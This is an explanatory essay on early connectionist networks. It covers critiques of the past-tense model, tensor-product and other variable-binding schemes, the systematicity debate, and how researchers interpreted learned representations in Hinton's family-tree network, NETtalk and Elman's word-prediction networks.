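### Did the designers build in the answer?

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published *On Language and Connectionism*, a long critique that objected, among other things, to the network's code for words. Because the code represents a word as an unordered collection of small pieces, the network can learn some patterns that no language uses as easily as those that languages do use. To reverse every word, for example, it need only connect each Wickelfeature to its mirror image, which is no harder than copying the word. The code also can't distinguish words that contain exactly the same triples, such as *algal* and *algalgal*, which Pinker and Prince cited from an Australian language. And because the network receives only sounds, it can't tell "ring" from "wring", although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung".

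Pinker and Prince also objected to the training schedule. When Rumelhart and McClelland added the 410 verbs, the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80%, and the errors began at that point. Pinker and Prince argued that the mix of verbs children hear or use doesn't change like this when they start to say "comed". Rumelhart and McClelland had already admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change, though they thought the sudden growth of a young child's vocabulary made it less artificial than it looks. I doubt the first ten passes were more than a convenient device, since the fall in performance depends on what the researchers added next.

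Later connectionists changed both the encoding and the training schedule. In 1991 Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach published a revised network without Wickelfeatures, and the title of their paper, *Implementations Are Not Conceptualizations*, sums up their defence. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman added hidden units, and their network made errors like "comed" without a sudden change in the training verbs. Prince and Pinker (1988) had warned against this kind of rescue. They argued that a simple network without hidden units makes predictions that can be shown to be false, but a class of networks general enough to learn anything explains nothing until someone says which rules it implements. In another letter, Pinker and Prince denied ever having claimed that such networks cannot in principle learn the past tense, and said their concern was how people learn it.

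The psycholinguists Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever made almost the opposite complaint, also in 1988, that the code contained too much linguistics. They argued that choices Rumelhart and McClelland presented as technical details made the network behave as though it knew a rule. The code partly supports this argument. English marks the regular past tense at the end of the word, and 100 of the 460 units describe only word endings. The choice between a *t* sound, as in "looked", and a *d* sound, as in "moved", depends on whether the verb's last sound is voiced, and voicing is one of the four dimensions. Rumelhart and McClelland say openly that they wanted features that would be "a convenient basis for capturing the regularities".

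The code does not contain the rule. All the weights start at zero, and a network with the same units could just as well learn a language that marks the past at the beginning of the verb. But the network didn't have to learn that voicing matters, or that sounds come in stops and nasals, because linguists had already discovered this. The simulation supports the claim that a network can follow a regular pattern without a stored rule. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that a child has no rule to work out, because the child would still have to find the categories.

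This objection applies to all hand-chosen microfeatures, and critics could make it so precisely only because the units had labels. The wider dispute never quite ended, and McClelland and Patterson later defended a connectionist account against the view of language that Pinker had developed from Chomsky's. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won, but they found that the network's core ideas had spread to many areas of language research.

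### Labelled units, unlabelled weights

Every weight in the past-tense network connects two labeled units, so one could write out all 211,600 as sentences of the form "if the root has this Wickelfeature, the past tense probably has that one". To explain their results, Rumelhart and McClelland instead turned to a network with eight input and eight output units, because there one can "actually examine the matrix of connection weights".

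Each input to the small network has one active unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8, which gives 18 patterns. The rule is to copy the first two and swap the third, so that 2 4 7 becomes 2 4 8. After training, the rule is easy to see in the weights. Input units 1 to 6 each have a large positive weight to their counterpart in the output, while input 7 excites output 8 and input 8 excites output 7.

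The researchers then made 1 4 7 an exception that stays 1 4 7, like a verb that does not change. They trained a fresh network on this exception and one regular pattern, and then on all 18 patterns. The network learned the exception but began getting it wrong when they added the other patterns. After 40 passes through the full set, it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right.

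By then units 1 and 4 both had strong positive weights to output 7 and strong negative ones to output 8. The positive weight from 4 represents the microinference "if 4, then probably 7", yet 2 4 7 and 3 4 7 must both produce 8. Other weights therefore had to change too, so that learning the exception didn't cause errors on similar patterns. Rumelhart and McClelland point out that the difference between the network's weights with and without the exception in training depends on which other patterns the network has learned, so this difference doesn't give a fixed definition of the network's knowledge of the exception.

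The problem is larger in the full network, because many more inputs contribute to each output unit and each weight matters less. The room network has the same kind of labels, but its designers calculated each weight separately from one pair of descriptors, so each weight can be interpreted on its own. In the past-tense network, the learning rule adjusted the weights together until their sums produced the right outputs, so the labels at either end of a weight do not show what it contributes.

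## How could a pattern over many units act as a symbol?

Suppose a network has one pattern for Mary, one for John and one for loving. If all three are active at once, the network could be representing either "Mary loves John" or "John loves Mary", and a person who knows the label of every unit still can't tell which. Adding microfeatures doesn't help, because a longer description of Mary doesn't settle whether she is the one who loves. The need to tie each item to its role is called the binding problem. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) attributes the trouble connectionists had with sentences, and even with plain sequences of words, to this problem.

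Most designers gave each role its own group of units, as McClelland and Kawamoto did for agents and instruments. Smolensky compares such groups to the registers of a computer. In a local version, one unit stands for "John as agent" and another for "John as patient". Memmi objects in *Connectionist Representations* that this builds particular structures into the wiring.

Having a separate group of units for each role also fails when a whole sentence has to fill a role. In "Anna thinks that Mary loves John", Mary already occupies the agent group, so there is no room for Anna. A symbolic program can write one expression inside another. To do the same, a network needs a pattern that represents a whole structure but can go wherever a single word's pattern can. It must also be able to use one item in two places. Touretzky and Derthick (1987), in *Symbol Structures in Connectionist Networks*, give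 the example "John loves Mary, but Mary only loves chocolate", where Mary is both loved and loving.

### Combining an identity with a role

Hinton and colleagues could not make the pattern for a whole by adding up the patterns for its parts, because in their scheme a pattern that contains another represents a kind of that thing. The pattern for a gorilla, for example, contains the pattern for "ape". If the pattern for a car contained the pattern for a wheel in the same way, the network would treat a car as a kind of wheel.

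One proposal was to combine each part's identity with its role before adding up the results. "Mary as agent" has its own pattern, which does not contain the pattern for Mary. The whole then counts as an instance of several types, each defined by having a certain part in a certain role. The proposal's example of such a type is men with wooden legs.

In the chapter's scheme, one group of units holds an identity, another holds a role, and further groups hold combinations of the two. The pattern in the role group determines which combination group exchanges activity with the identity group. The network can load "Mary" into the agent role and later retrieve Mary by setting the role group to "agent". It can hold several combinations at once but can make only one explicit at a time. Hinton and colleagues thought this might help explain why people, whose brains work in parallel, seem to handle complex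 structures one after another.

They compare the combined patterns to pointers, the addresses a computer program uses to refer to data stored elsewhere. A pointer lets one large structure refer to another without containing all its detail. Hinton later suggested that the shorter pattern should keep some of the content of the structure it stands for. In Touretzky and Derthick's account of the idea, the pattern for a horse might include features for hooves, mane and tail, but in less detail than the full patterns for those parts.

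### Touretzky and Hinton's production system

Touretzky and Hinton's 1985 network ran if-then rules on distributed symbols. Its memory held triples of letters, such as (F A B), and each rule had two triples in its condition. One such rule might be "if memory contains (*x* A B) and (*x* C D), add (*x* E F)", where *x* can be any letter. To apply it, the network had to find two stored triples that began with the same letter and copy that letter into a new triple. This is also a binding problem, since *x* had no fixed value until the network found matching triples.

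Touretzky used a similar memory in BoltzCONS, a network for storing trees, which Touretzky and Derthick describe in more detail. It has 2,000 units and an alphabet of 25 letters. A randomly generated table gives each unit six letters for each of the three positions, and the unit responds to any triple it can form from them, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples. Conversely, each triple activates about

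(6/25)³ × 2,000 ≈ 28 units

The network stores a triple by switching on that triple's 28 units. It stores further triples on top of the first, in the same 2,000 units. The memory is meant to hold about a dozen of the 15,625 possible triples at a time.

We can work out from the table when this fails. Suppose the memory holds ten triples that all begin with F A. If an eleventh such triple, (F A W), has not been stored, about 26 of its 28 units are still on because they also respond to at least one of the stored ten. (F A W) is therefore hard to distinguish from a stored triple. For an unrelated triple such as (G K Q), only about one of the 28 units is on. Touretzky and Derthick describe this blurring among similar items and report Hinton's suggestion that it may explain why people can keep only about seven things in mind.

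Every unit in this memory has an exact label, a list of 18 letters, but Touretzky and Derthick point out that an observer who sees one active unit cannot tell which triple it belongs to. To decode its memory, the network needs a second set of 2,000 units, which receives the whole pattern. These units inhibit one another until only about 28 remain on, enough for a single triple. Three more groups of units then turn this triple into letters. If the network fixes one of the letters in advance, it retrieves a triple that contains that letter.

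BoltzCONS can store trees as triples of letters. One letter in each triple identifies a branching point, and the other two identify what hangs from it, which may be further branching points. The letters work as pointers that the network can follow in both directions, whereas an ordinary computer can follow them only forwards. But the patterns for the letters are arbitrary and have no microfeatures, so what BoltzCONS stores about one symbol does not carry over to similar ones.

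### Tensor products

Smolensky's tensor product gives a general formula for combining an identity with a role. He calls the item a filler. A filler is a pattern **f** over one group of units, and a role is a pattern **r** over another. A third group has one binding unit for every pair of a filler unit and a role unit, and the activation of each binding unit is the product of the activations of its pair. This grid of products is the tensor product, written **f** ⊗ **r**. To represent a whole structure **s**, the network adds up the grids for all its bindings:

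**s** = Σᵢ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ

An invented example shows how this distinguishes "Mary loves John" from "John loves Mary". The filler units stand for the microfeatures "female", "male" and "human", so Mary is (1, 0, 1) and John is (0, 1, 1). Two role units represent the agent role as (2, 1) and the patient role as (1, 2). The example leaves out the verb because it would need a third role and at least one more role unit.

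| Binding unit | Mary as agent | John as patient | Mary loves John | John loves Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| female × role unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| female × role unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| male × role unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| male × role unit 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| human × role unit 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| human × role unit 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The fourth column is the sum of the second and third. The same people take part in both sentences, but the patterns differ.

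The network recovers the agent with what Smolensky calls an unbinding vector **u**, which gives 1 when multiplied by the agent role and 0 when multiplied by the patient role. Here **u** is (2/3, −1/3), because 2 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1 and 1 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0. For each microfeature, the network multiplies the values of the two binding units by these numbers and adds the results. In "Mary loves John", "female" gives 2 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1, "male" gives 1 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0, and "human" gives 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 1. The result is (1, 0, 1), the pattern for Mary. The unbinding vector for the patient, (−1/3, 2/3), gives John in the same way.

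Smolensky proves that this always works if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Multiplying the whole structure by **u**ᵢ gives

Σⱼ **f**ⱼ (**r**ⱼ · **u**ᵢ) = **f**ᵢ

because every product in brackets is 0 except the one for role *i*, which is 1. The price is that the network needs at least as many role units as there are roles.

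A network can use the role vectors themselves instead of computing unbinding vectors, but then the answer is exact only if the roles are at right angles. The roles in the example are far from that, so multiplying "Mary loves John" by the agent role gives (5, 4, 9), which is five times Mary plus four times John. Smolensky shows that when role vectors have equal length, a wrong filler is mixed into the answer in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two roles, which is 0.8 here.

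Such leaks may sometimes be useful. Derthick's micro-KLONE, a network that answers questions about people and things, gives "job" and "hobby" similar role patterns. Its knowledge includes the facts that John is a computer scientist and that computer scientists have no hobbies. Touretzky and Derthick hoped the network would answer "computer science" when asked what John's hobby would be if he had one.

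Smolensky also found that nearly all earlier connectionist codes for structure were special cases of the tensor product. If each role has a single unit, the product is a set of separate groups of units, one for each role. The Wickelfeatures of the past-tense network are products of three patterns, but leave out many of the binding units. Touretzky and Hinton's memory leaves out far more. In Smolensky's analysis, a memory of 2,000 units corresponds to a full product of three groups of 2,000, which would have eight billion binding units.

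A binding unit has a readable label if both of its parents do. "Female × agent" would be clear enough, but role unit 2 in the table is active for both agents and patients, so "female × role unit 2" means little. Smolensky acknowledges that with arbitrary patterns the products are "even more visually opaque" than the patterns that go into them, but adds that the mathematics stays just as simple. A person can read the pattern exactly by using the role vectors, but not by looking at the units alone.

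### What depth costs

With *n* filler units and *m* role units, one level of structure takes *n* × *m* binding units. If this structure then fills a role in a larger one, the network multiplies the whole grid by another role pattern, so *d* levels take

*n* × *m*ᵈ

units. Ten filler units and three role units need 30 binding units for "Mary loves John" and 90 when Anna thinks it. Five levels need 2,430 and ten levels need 590,490. Smolensky calls this growth "potentially prohibitive". He lists among the open problems what happens when designers control it by throwing binding units away.

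A network can save units by having more roles than role units, which makes exact recovery impossible. Smolensky calculates what happens if the role vectors point in random directions. With *N* role units, the total intrusion from other roles is expected to match the strength of the correct filler once the structure has about

1 + √(π(*N* − 1)/2)

bindings. This comes to 13 bindings for 100 role units and 26 for 400. He considers the estimate conservative, since intrusions have different signs and partly cancel. The network has no sharp limit, as it would with a fixed number of groups, and its answers just become noisier.

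In return, the network can operate on a structure without taking it apart. Fixed weights can turn the pattern for a tree into the pattern for its left branch, whatever the tree contains. The network can also find where an item occurs in a tree with a single multiplication, whereas a conventional program would search branch by branch.

### Pollack's learned patterns

Jordan Pollack avoided the growth by training a network to compress patterns. His recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), published between 1988 and 1990, is an early recursive autoencoder. Its input and output layers each have room for two patterns, and its hidden layer has room for one. Backpropagation trains the network to reproduce its input at the output. Because everything has to pass through the smaller hidden layer, the lower half of the network learns to compress two patterns into one and the upper half learns to restore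 them.

To encode "Mary loves John", the network first compresses the patterns for "loves" and "John" into one, then compresses that pattern together with the one for "Mary". The result has the same number of units as the pattern for "Mary" alone, so it can itself become part of a larger sentence, and further levels of nesting add no units. *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum* (Blank, Meeden and Marshall, 1991) emphasises that a composite of symbols is itself a symbol, with the same general form as its parts.

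The unbinding vectors of a tensor product can be calculated from the role vectors, and they work for any filler, including new ones. Pollack's network has no such formula. Its decoder uses trained weights, which restore the parts only approximately, and only for structures similar enough to those in its training. The decoder also needs some way to determine whether a restored pattern is a word or another compound to unpack. The number of units stays constant as structures deepen, but each further level has to fit into the same limited precision.

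Blank and colleagues stress that a learned pattern, unlike a program's symbol, reflects how the item it represents is used. A symbolic program works just as well if someone replaces the word "waiter" with "xyz" throughout. In a trained network, the symbol might be (0.562, −0.891, −0.143, −0.382, 0.966), and replacing it with an arbitrary pattern would change the results, because training gives similar patterns to items with similar uses. The pattern may also shift slightly with context. Other networks can use such patterns without decoding them. For example, David Chalmers trained one to turn the compressed pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for the corresponding passive.

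Nobody chose the microfeatures in a RAAM, so the individual numbers have no assigned meaning, and a pattern can be read only with the decoder that was trained with it. In Hinton's and Smolensky's schemes, a person could trace a composite back to patterns whose units had labels. Memmi calls distributed representations like RAAM's "rather opaque for the human user" and recommends studying them with statistical tools. He also notes that tensor products, BoltzCONS and RAAM all need several sub-networks and some external control to recover the parts.

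### Are microfeatures parts?

The philosophical dispute over these methods is about what makes one representation part of another. Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the sentence "John loves Mary", which literally contains the word "Mary". Because an expression contains its parts in this way, a machine can apply rules to the expression's form, however complicated the parts are.

Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that microfeatures are parts of a concept. If the pattern for "cup" includes the microfeature "has a handle", this expresses a relation between meanings: cups are among the things with handles. The phrase "has a handle" is no more a part of the concept than "unmarried man" is a part of the word "bachelor". On this view, the coffee that Smolensky found by subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee would be a set of properties, not a constituent.

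Fodor and Pylyshyn's strongest evidence is systematicity, their term for the way that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts arranged differently, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were just a node in a network.

They also considered the identity and role combinations of the 1986 chapter, and objected to features such as "John as subject" and "Mary as object". First, a set that contains these two features and "loves" has many subsets, and some of them, such as "John as subject" with "Mary as object", don't correspond to any part of the sentence. Second, if the network represents at once that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally, the set of active features doesn't show who loves whom. One could add a feature for "agent of a loving of Mary", but then the number of basic features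 approaches the number of possible sentences. They cited an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about as many well-formed English sentences of twenty words as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. If the features instead had an inner structure, they argued, connectionists would have adopted the symbolic theory after all.

Smolensky says that his work on tensor products began as a response to this attack. It answers the objection about basic features better than the 1986 sketch did, because "Mary as agent" is no longer basic. The network computes it from a pattern for Mary and a pattern for agents, and uses the same pattern for Mary in "Mary as patient". The simplest version still has the confusion between two thoughts, because the patterns for "Mary loves John" and "Ann loves Bill" have the same sum as those for "Mary loves Bill" and "Ann loves John".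 Smolensky describes the same ambiguity with pairs of letters. His remedy is to bind Mary to a more specific role, such as "lover of John". This role is itself a product of simpler patterns, so the network needs more units but no new basic patterns.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain systematicity unless their representations had real parts, but that a network with such parts would only be a way of building a symbolic machine, and psychologists could ignore it as they ignore the wiring of a computer. Smolensky wanted to avoid both outcomes. His patterns have parts that an analyst can recover exactly, but the network works on them through soft constraints instead of applying rules to one symbol after another. He thought a network that merely implemented a symbolic program would be "just as brittle" as the program.

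In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that the parts of a tensor product are not real parts. A sentence written on a page contains its words, so those words can affect what a reader or a machine does next. When the six units in the table represent "Mary loves John", Mary's pattern (1, 0, 1) is not active on any group of units. An analyst can calculate the pattern, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that it cannot cause anything because it is not present in the network.

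This argument seems weaker than it first looks. Suppose a further unit receives a weight of 2/3 from "female × role unit 1" and −1/3 from "female × role unit 2". Its net input is 1 if the agent is female and 0 if not, regardless of the patient. Someone who knows the role vectors can predict the input of 1 from the fact that Mary is the agent, but would find it hard to see from the six numbers alone. Mary's pattern therefore helps to explain what the network does, though whether it counts as a cause depends on what "cause" means.

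Fodor and McLaughlin's second argument is harder to answer. A designer can build a network that represents "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" equally well, but could just as easily build one that represents only the first. If human thought is systematic as a matter of natural law, a theory should explain why it has to be, not just show that a network can be. In the table, the two sentences are represented equally well only because the example uses the same two fillers for both roles.

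Hadley disputes both arguments and adds that if Fodor and McLaughlin were right, probably no other connectionist system of the time would do better than Smolensky's. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* also defends Smolensky, relying on Smolensky's separation between the level at which patterns have meanings and the level at which units interact. After Smolensky announced that the problem was solved in principle, Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) argued that the solution still did not work.

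Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, note that large language models write complex grammatical sentences and working programs without the built-in parts and rules that many people thought this would require. They suggest that training on huge amounts of text may itself teach a network to combine familiar pieces in new ways. These abilities make it hard to maintain that a network needs built-in symbolic machinery to behave systematically, but they don't show how the models work inside.

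Russin and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy language devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates form a hundred possible sentences. A speaker could understand them by knowing the twenty words and how to combine them, or by having memorised a hundred separate meanings. Both kinds of speaker would behave identically on those sentences. One way to distinguish them is to introduce an eleventh name in a single sentence and see whether the speaker understands it with the other nine predicates. Another is to look in the speaker's internal states for parts that correspond to the words, which in a trained network means finding patterns that nobody assigned.

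## What did the first networks that learned their own features represent?

Pollack's networks learned patterns that only their own decoders could read. In a few other networks of the same period, backpropagation produced hidden units, or groups of patterns, that a person could name. The standard examples are Hinton's family-tree network of 1986, the reading-aloud network NETtalk of 1987, and the word-prediction networks that the psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman published in 1990 and 1991. All of them used a separate input unit for each item, so the input did not encode which people, letters or words were alike.

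Backpropagation starts at the output. For an output unit *j* with activation *y* and desired value *d*, it computes an error signal:

δⱼ = (*d*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ) *y*ⱼ (1 − *y*ⱼ)

A hidden unit *i* has no desired value, so its signal is a weighted sum of the signals of the units it feeds:

δᵢ = *y*ᵢ (1 − *y*ᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ δⱼ

Each weight then changes by the learning rate times the receiving unit's δ times the sending unit's activation. Suppose a network has to output "James" as the father of both Colin and Charlotte. In both cases the error comes from the same output units and travels back through the same weights. Training therefore changes Colin's and Charlotte's connections in much the same way, and the hidden patterns for the two become more alike.

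### Two families of the same shape

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) uses two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope have a son, Arthur, and a daughter, Victoria. Andrew and Christine have a son, James, and a daughter, Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur marries Margaret, and Jennifer marries Charles. The Italian tree has the same shape, so each person has a counterpart in the other tree, such as Alfonso for Colin.

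The facts are triples of a person, a relation and a second person, such as (Colin, has-father, James). There are twelve relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives the first two terms and has to switch on the unit for the second person. Colin has two aunts, so when the network receives Colin and has-aunt, it has to switch on both aunts' units. The trees give 104 pairs of a person and a relation that have at least one answer. Counting each aunt and uncle separately gives 112 triples, the figure Hinton used in *Learning to predict the next word*, a lecture for his 2012 online course.

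The 24 input units for people feed six hidden units, and the 12 input units for relations feed another six. These 12 hidden units feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds the 24 output units. The network has 576 weights, not counting any thresholds, compared with 211,600 in the past-tense network.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions. After 1,500 passes it answered all 100 correctly, with every right answer above 0.8 and every other output below 0.2. He then tested it on the remaining four, counting an answer as correct if the right unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below. He ran the experiment twice from different random starting weights, and the network got four right the first time and three the second.

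Eight answers are a small sample, but guessing among 24 people would succeed only about once in 24 tries. A network that only learned which inputs go with which outputs would tend to avoid the right answer, because the first person in each test question had appeared with other people during training but never with the correct answer.

### What the six person units encoded

These units are unusually easy to inspect because only one of the 24 person inputs is on at a time. A unit's activation therefore depends on a single weight, apart from any constant threshold. A large positive weight brings it close to 1, a weight near zero leaves it near 0.5, and a large negative weight brings it close to 0. A picture of a unit's 24 weights shows how it responds to every person.

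Unit 1 has positive weights from the English people and negative weights from the Italians. The English people in the data have only English relatives, so the unit halves the number of possible answers. Most of the other units don't depend on nationality, so Colin and Alfonso have very similar patterns.

Unit 2 encodes generation. It has large positive weights from the four grandparents in each tree, large negative weights from the two grandchildren, and weights near zero from the people in between. The network learned this three-valued feature without having it specified in advance.

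Unit 6 encodes which branch of the family a person belongs to. Andrew, Christine, James, Jennifer and Charles, the people on the right-hand side of the English tree, have negative weights to it. Branch is useful because close relatives are usually on the same side. Hinton describes the same feature in a 1989 survey of learning procedures, but calls the unit number 4.

Hinton gives no label for the remaining three person units. None of the six encodes sex, which at first surprised him. His explanation is that each of the twelve relations already determines the sex of the answer, as "father" does. One of the six relation units serves only to predict the sex of the second person. If the relations had included "spouse", he argues, the network would have been under more pressure to encode the first person's sex as well. So the network learned the properties it needed to answer its questions, which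 are not always the ones a person would mention first.

We can work out how much the other units must contribute beyond the labelled ones by going through the questions one by one. The table groups the English people by generation and branch, and the Italian groups match.

| People | Generation | Branch | Questions that these labels leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher, Penelope | oldest | left | none |
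| Andrew, Christine | oldest | right | none |
| Arthur, Margaret, Victoria | middle | left | who is Margaret's husband, and who is Victoria's? |
| James, Jennifer, Charles | middle | right | who is James's wife, and who is Charles's? |
| Colin, Charlotte | youngest | both | none |

The labels do not distinguish Christopher from Penelope, but no question requires it, because they have the same son and daughter, and the relation "wife" or "husband" is enough to identify the spouse. Together with the relation, nationality, generation and branch determine the answers to 96 of the 104 questions. For the other eight, the network has to distinguish Margaret from Victoria and James from Charles, and do the same for their Italian counterparts. It could do so through the unlabelled units or through small differences in the labelled ones, and neither would need to correspond to a property with a simple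 name.

### Why the labels explain the test answers

Suppose "Jennifer has-father" is one of the questions left out of training. Jennifer is English, in the middle generation and on the right-hand branch. A father is male, one generation older and of the same nationality, and in this case he is also on the same branch. Only Andrew fits. Training covered each part of this inference, or microinference, through other questions, such as who James's father is and who the father of Jennifer's Italian counterpart is. Each microinference applies to many facts.

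The labels also fit the one fault he reports in the test answers. Whenever the network answered a held-out question, it slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family too. One would expect this if only one or two units encode nationality and the rest respond the same way to both people.

The evidence is weaker for how the network gets from the input features to the answer. Hinton labels the units that receive the person and the relation, but none of the 12 central units, where the network has to combine the two. The network behaves as if it made microinferences about generation and nationality, but he does not show which weights would implement them.

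He also suggests listing the people for whom a unit is active instead of giving the unit a meaning, which avoids arguing about whether the network understands what "old" means. Each unit then divides the 24 people into two sets, and a good representation is a group of divisions that makes the facts easy to express. He compares this to chemists sorting substances into acids, bases and salts so that they can state laws about them. He adds that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made of a very large number of statistical laws if working out its predictions took heavy computation.

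### The narrow layer and weight decay

In the 2012 lecture, Hinton says he placed the narrow layers to force the network to learn interesting representations. With six units for 24 people, the network cannot give each person a separate unit. But six on-off units have 64 patterns, enough to give each person an arbitrary code, so the narrow layer alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful code. The network also uses the same later weights for every question, and with few units it can produce the right answers only if people who need similar answers have similar patterns.

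Hinton also used weight decay, which he says he introduced to make the weights easier to interpret. After every update, the program reduced each weight by 0.2%. Over 1,500 passes, a weight that made no difference to the error would shrink to about 5% of its starting size (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A useful weight stops shrinking when the error signal restores as much as the decay removes. The size of a final weight therefore indicates how useful it is, and most of the random starting values disappear.

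Training took longer with weight decay. Without it, the network reached negligible error after 573 passes, whereas the weights in Hinton's figures come from a run of 1,500 passes with decay.

Weight decay can also make a network harder to read. It favours solutions in which the sum of the squared weights is small, and two units with weights of *w*/2 have a smaller sum than one unit with a weight of *w*:

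(*w*/2)² + (*w*/2)² = *w*²/2

Weight decay shrinks the weights a unit doesn't need, but it doesn't favor keeping each feature in a single unit. As Hinton notes, two units therefore sometimes develop nearly the same weights and represent the same feature.

### NETtalk

NETtalk turns English spelling into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave it a seven-letter window that moves along the text. The network predicts the phoneme for the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units stand for articulatory features, such as "voiced" or "nasal", and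 the other five encode stress and syllable boundaries. The program picks the phoneme whose code is closest to the output.

One version learned from 1,024 words of a first-grader's recorded speech. It soon distinguished vowels from consonants, but it used one sound for all vowels and another for all consonants, so its speech sounded like babbling. Its speech was understandable after ten passes through the words. After 50 passes, it chose the right phoneme 95% of the time on those words and 78% of the time on 439 further words from the same child.

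Another version, with 120 hidden units, reached 98% accuracy on the thousand most common words in a pocket dictionary, many of which have irregular spellings. It then got 77% of the phonemes right across all 20,012 words in the dictionary. Without hidden units, the network stopped improving at 82% on the thousand words. The hidden units therefore improved accuracy, and they could not have done so by storing words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimate that their standard network of 80 hidden units holds about 80,000 bits of information, while the dictionary requires nearly two million.

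They examined the hidden units of a standard network trained to 95% accuracy on the thousand words. For any input, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active and most of the rest were nearly inactive. A few were easy to interpret, including one that responded only to vowels. Many others were active mainly for certain letters, sounds or pairings of the two, but most helped represent more than one regularity.

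So the researchers looked at whole patterns instead. They took every pairing of a letter with a sound in the training words, such as *c* pronounced as *k*, and averaged the activity of each hidden unit over all its occurrences. This gave 79 patterns of 80 numbers each. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which works as follows:

1. Treat each pattern as a group of its own.
2. Measure the distance between every two groups. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used the distance between their two most dissimilar members.
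3. Merge the two closest groups, and repeat until only one is left.

The order of the merges forms a tree, in which similar patterns share a low branch. In NETtalk's tree, the vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowel patterns grouped mainly by letter, while the consonant patterns grouped more by similarity of sound.

Clustering produces a tree from any numbers, so the result needs checking. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and the researchers could not find units in different networks that did the same job. But the trees had the same main branches and differed only in some details. The researchers concluded that the stable properties of a network belong to groups of units, and suggested that neuroscientists might find the same in the brain.

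The designers' choice of output features could have produced some of this structure. The output units use one set of features for vowels, such as "high" and "low", and largely another for consonants, such as "stop" and "nasal", so training pushes the hidden units towards the same division. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* partly answers this doubt. It combined clustering with factor analysis to study a version of the network that used no articulatory features, and again found that the main distinction was between vowels and consonants. The hidden patterns for vowels also seemed to reflect the height of the vowel and its place in the mouth. The input could have contributed too, since vowels and consonants tend to have different neighbours in English spelling. Clustering the same network before training would have shown how much, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg do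 not report doing so.

### Elman's word prediction

Elman wanted to know whether a network could find grammatical classes from word order alone. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), he trained one to predict the next word of a text. To give it a memory, he copied the hidden units' activations into context units after each word and fed them back to the hidden units along with the next word. The hidden pattern therefore depended on the current word and what came before it.

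A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words, using templates that specified which kinds of noun could go with which kinds of verb. The network had 150 hidden units and went through the text six times, learning to predict the next word. The next word was not fully predictable, so the best the network could do was to activate each possible word according to how likely it was. Words that occur in similar places call for similar predictions, so training gives them similar hidden patterns.

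Elman averaged the hidden pattern for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree divided first into nouns and verbs, and the verbs divided according to whether they take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided into people and animals, and the inanimate nouns included groups of foods and breakable things. He then replaced "man" throughout the text with a new word, "zog", whose input unit the network had never used. Without further training, the pattern for "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had occupied, because the context was enough to show what kind of word it was.

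Averaging hides the slight differences between the patterns that "boy" produced after different words, much as Smolensky's representation of coffee depended on its container. Elman studied these differences in his 1991 work, using new sentences with relative clauses. In "boy who boys chase chases boy", for example, the network has to retain across three words the information that the subject is singular. The network had 70 hidden units in its main layer.

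Here he used principal components analysis, which looks for directions rather than groups. The first component is the direction in which the patterns vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The position of a pattern *h* along component *k* is

scoreₖ = Σᵢ *v*ₖᵢ (*h*ᵢ − average of *h*ᵢ)

where *v*ₖᵢ is the share of hidden unit *i* in that component. All 70 units can contribute to each score. Elman followed the scores word by word, so that a sentence became a path, or trajectory. When he compared two sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, the paths separated along the second component and stayed apart until the main verb needed the information. To show how deeply a clause was embedded, he plotted the first component against the eleventh.

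The eleventh component accounts for little of the overall variation, so someone looking only at the largest components would miss it. Elman found it by comparing sentences whose structure he already knew.

### Units, clusters and trajectories

The three projects looked for meaning in different places.

| Network | What the researchers examined | What they could name | What stayed unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
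| Family trees | the weights into six person units and six relation units | nationality, generation, branch, sex of the answer | three person units and the central layer |
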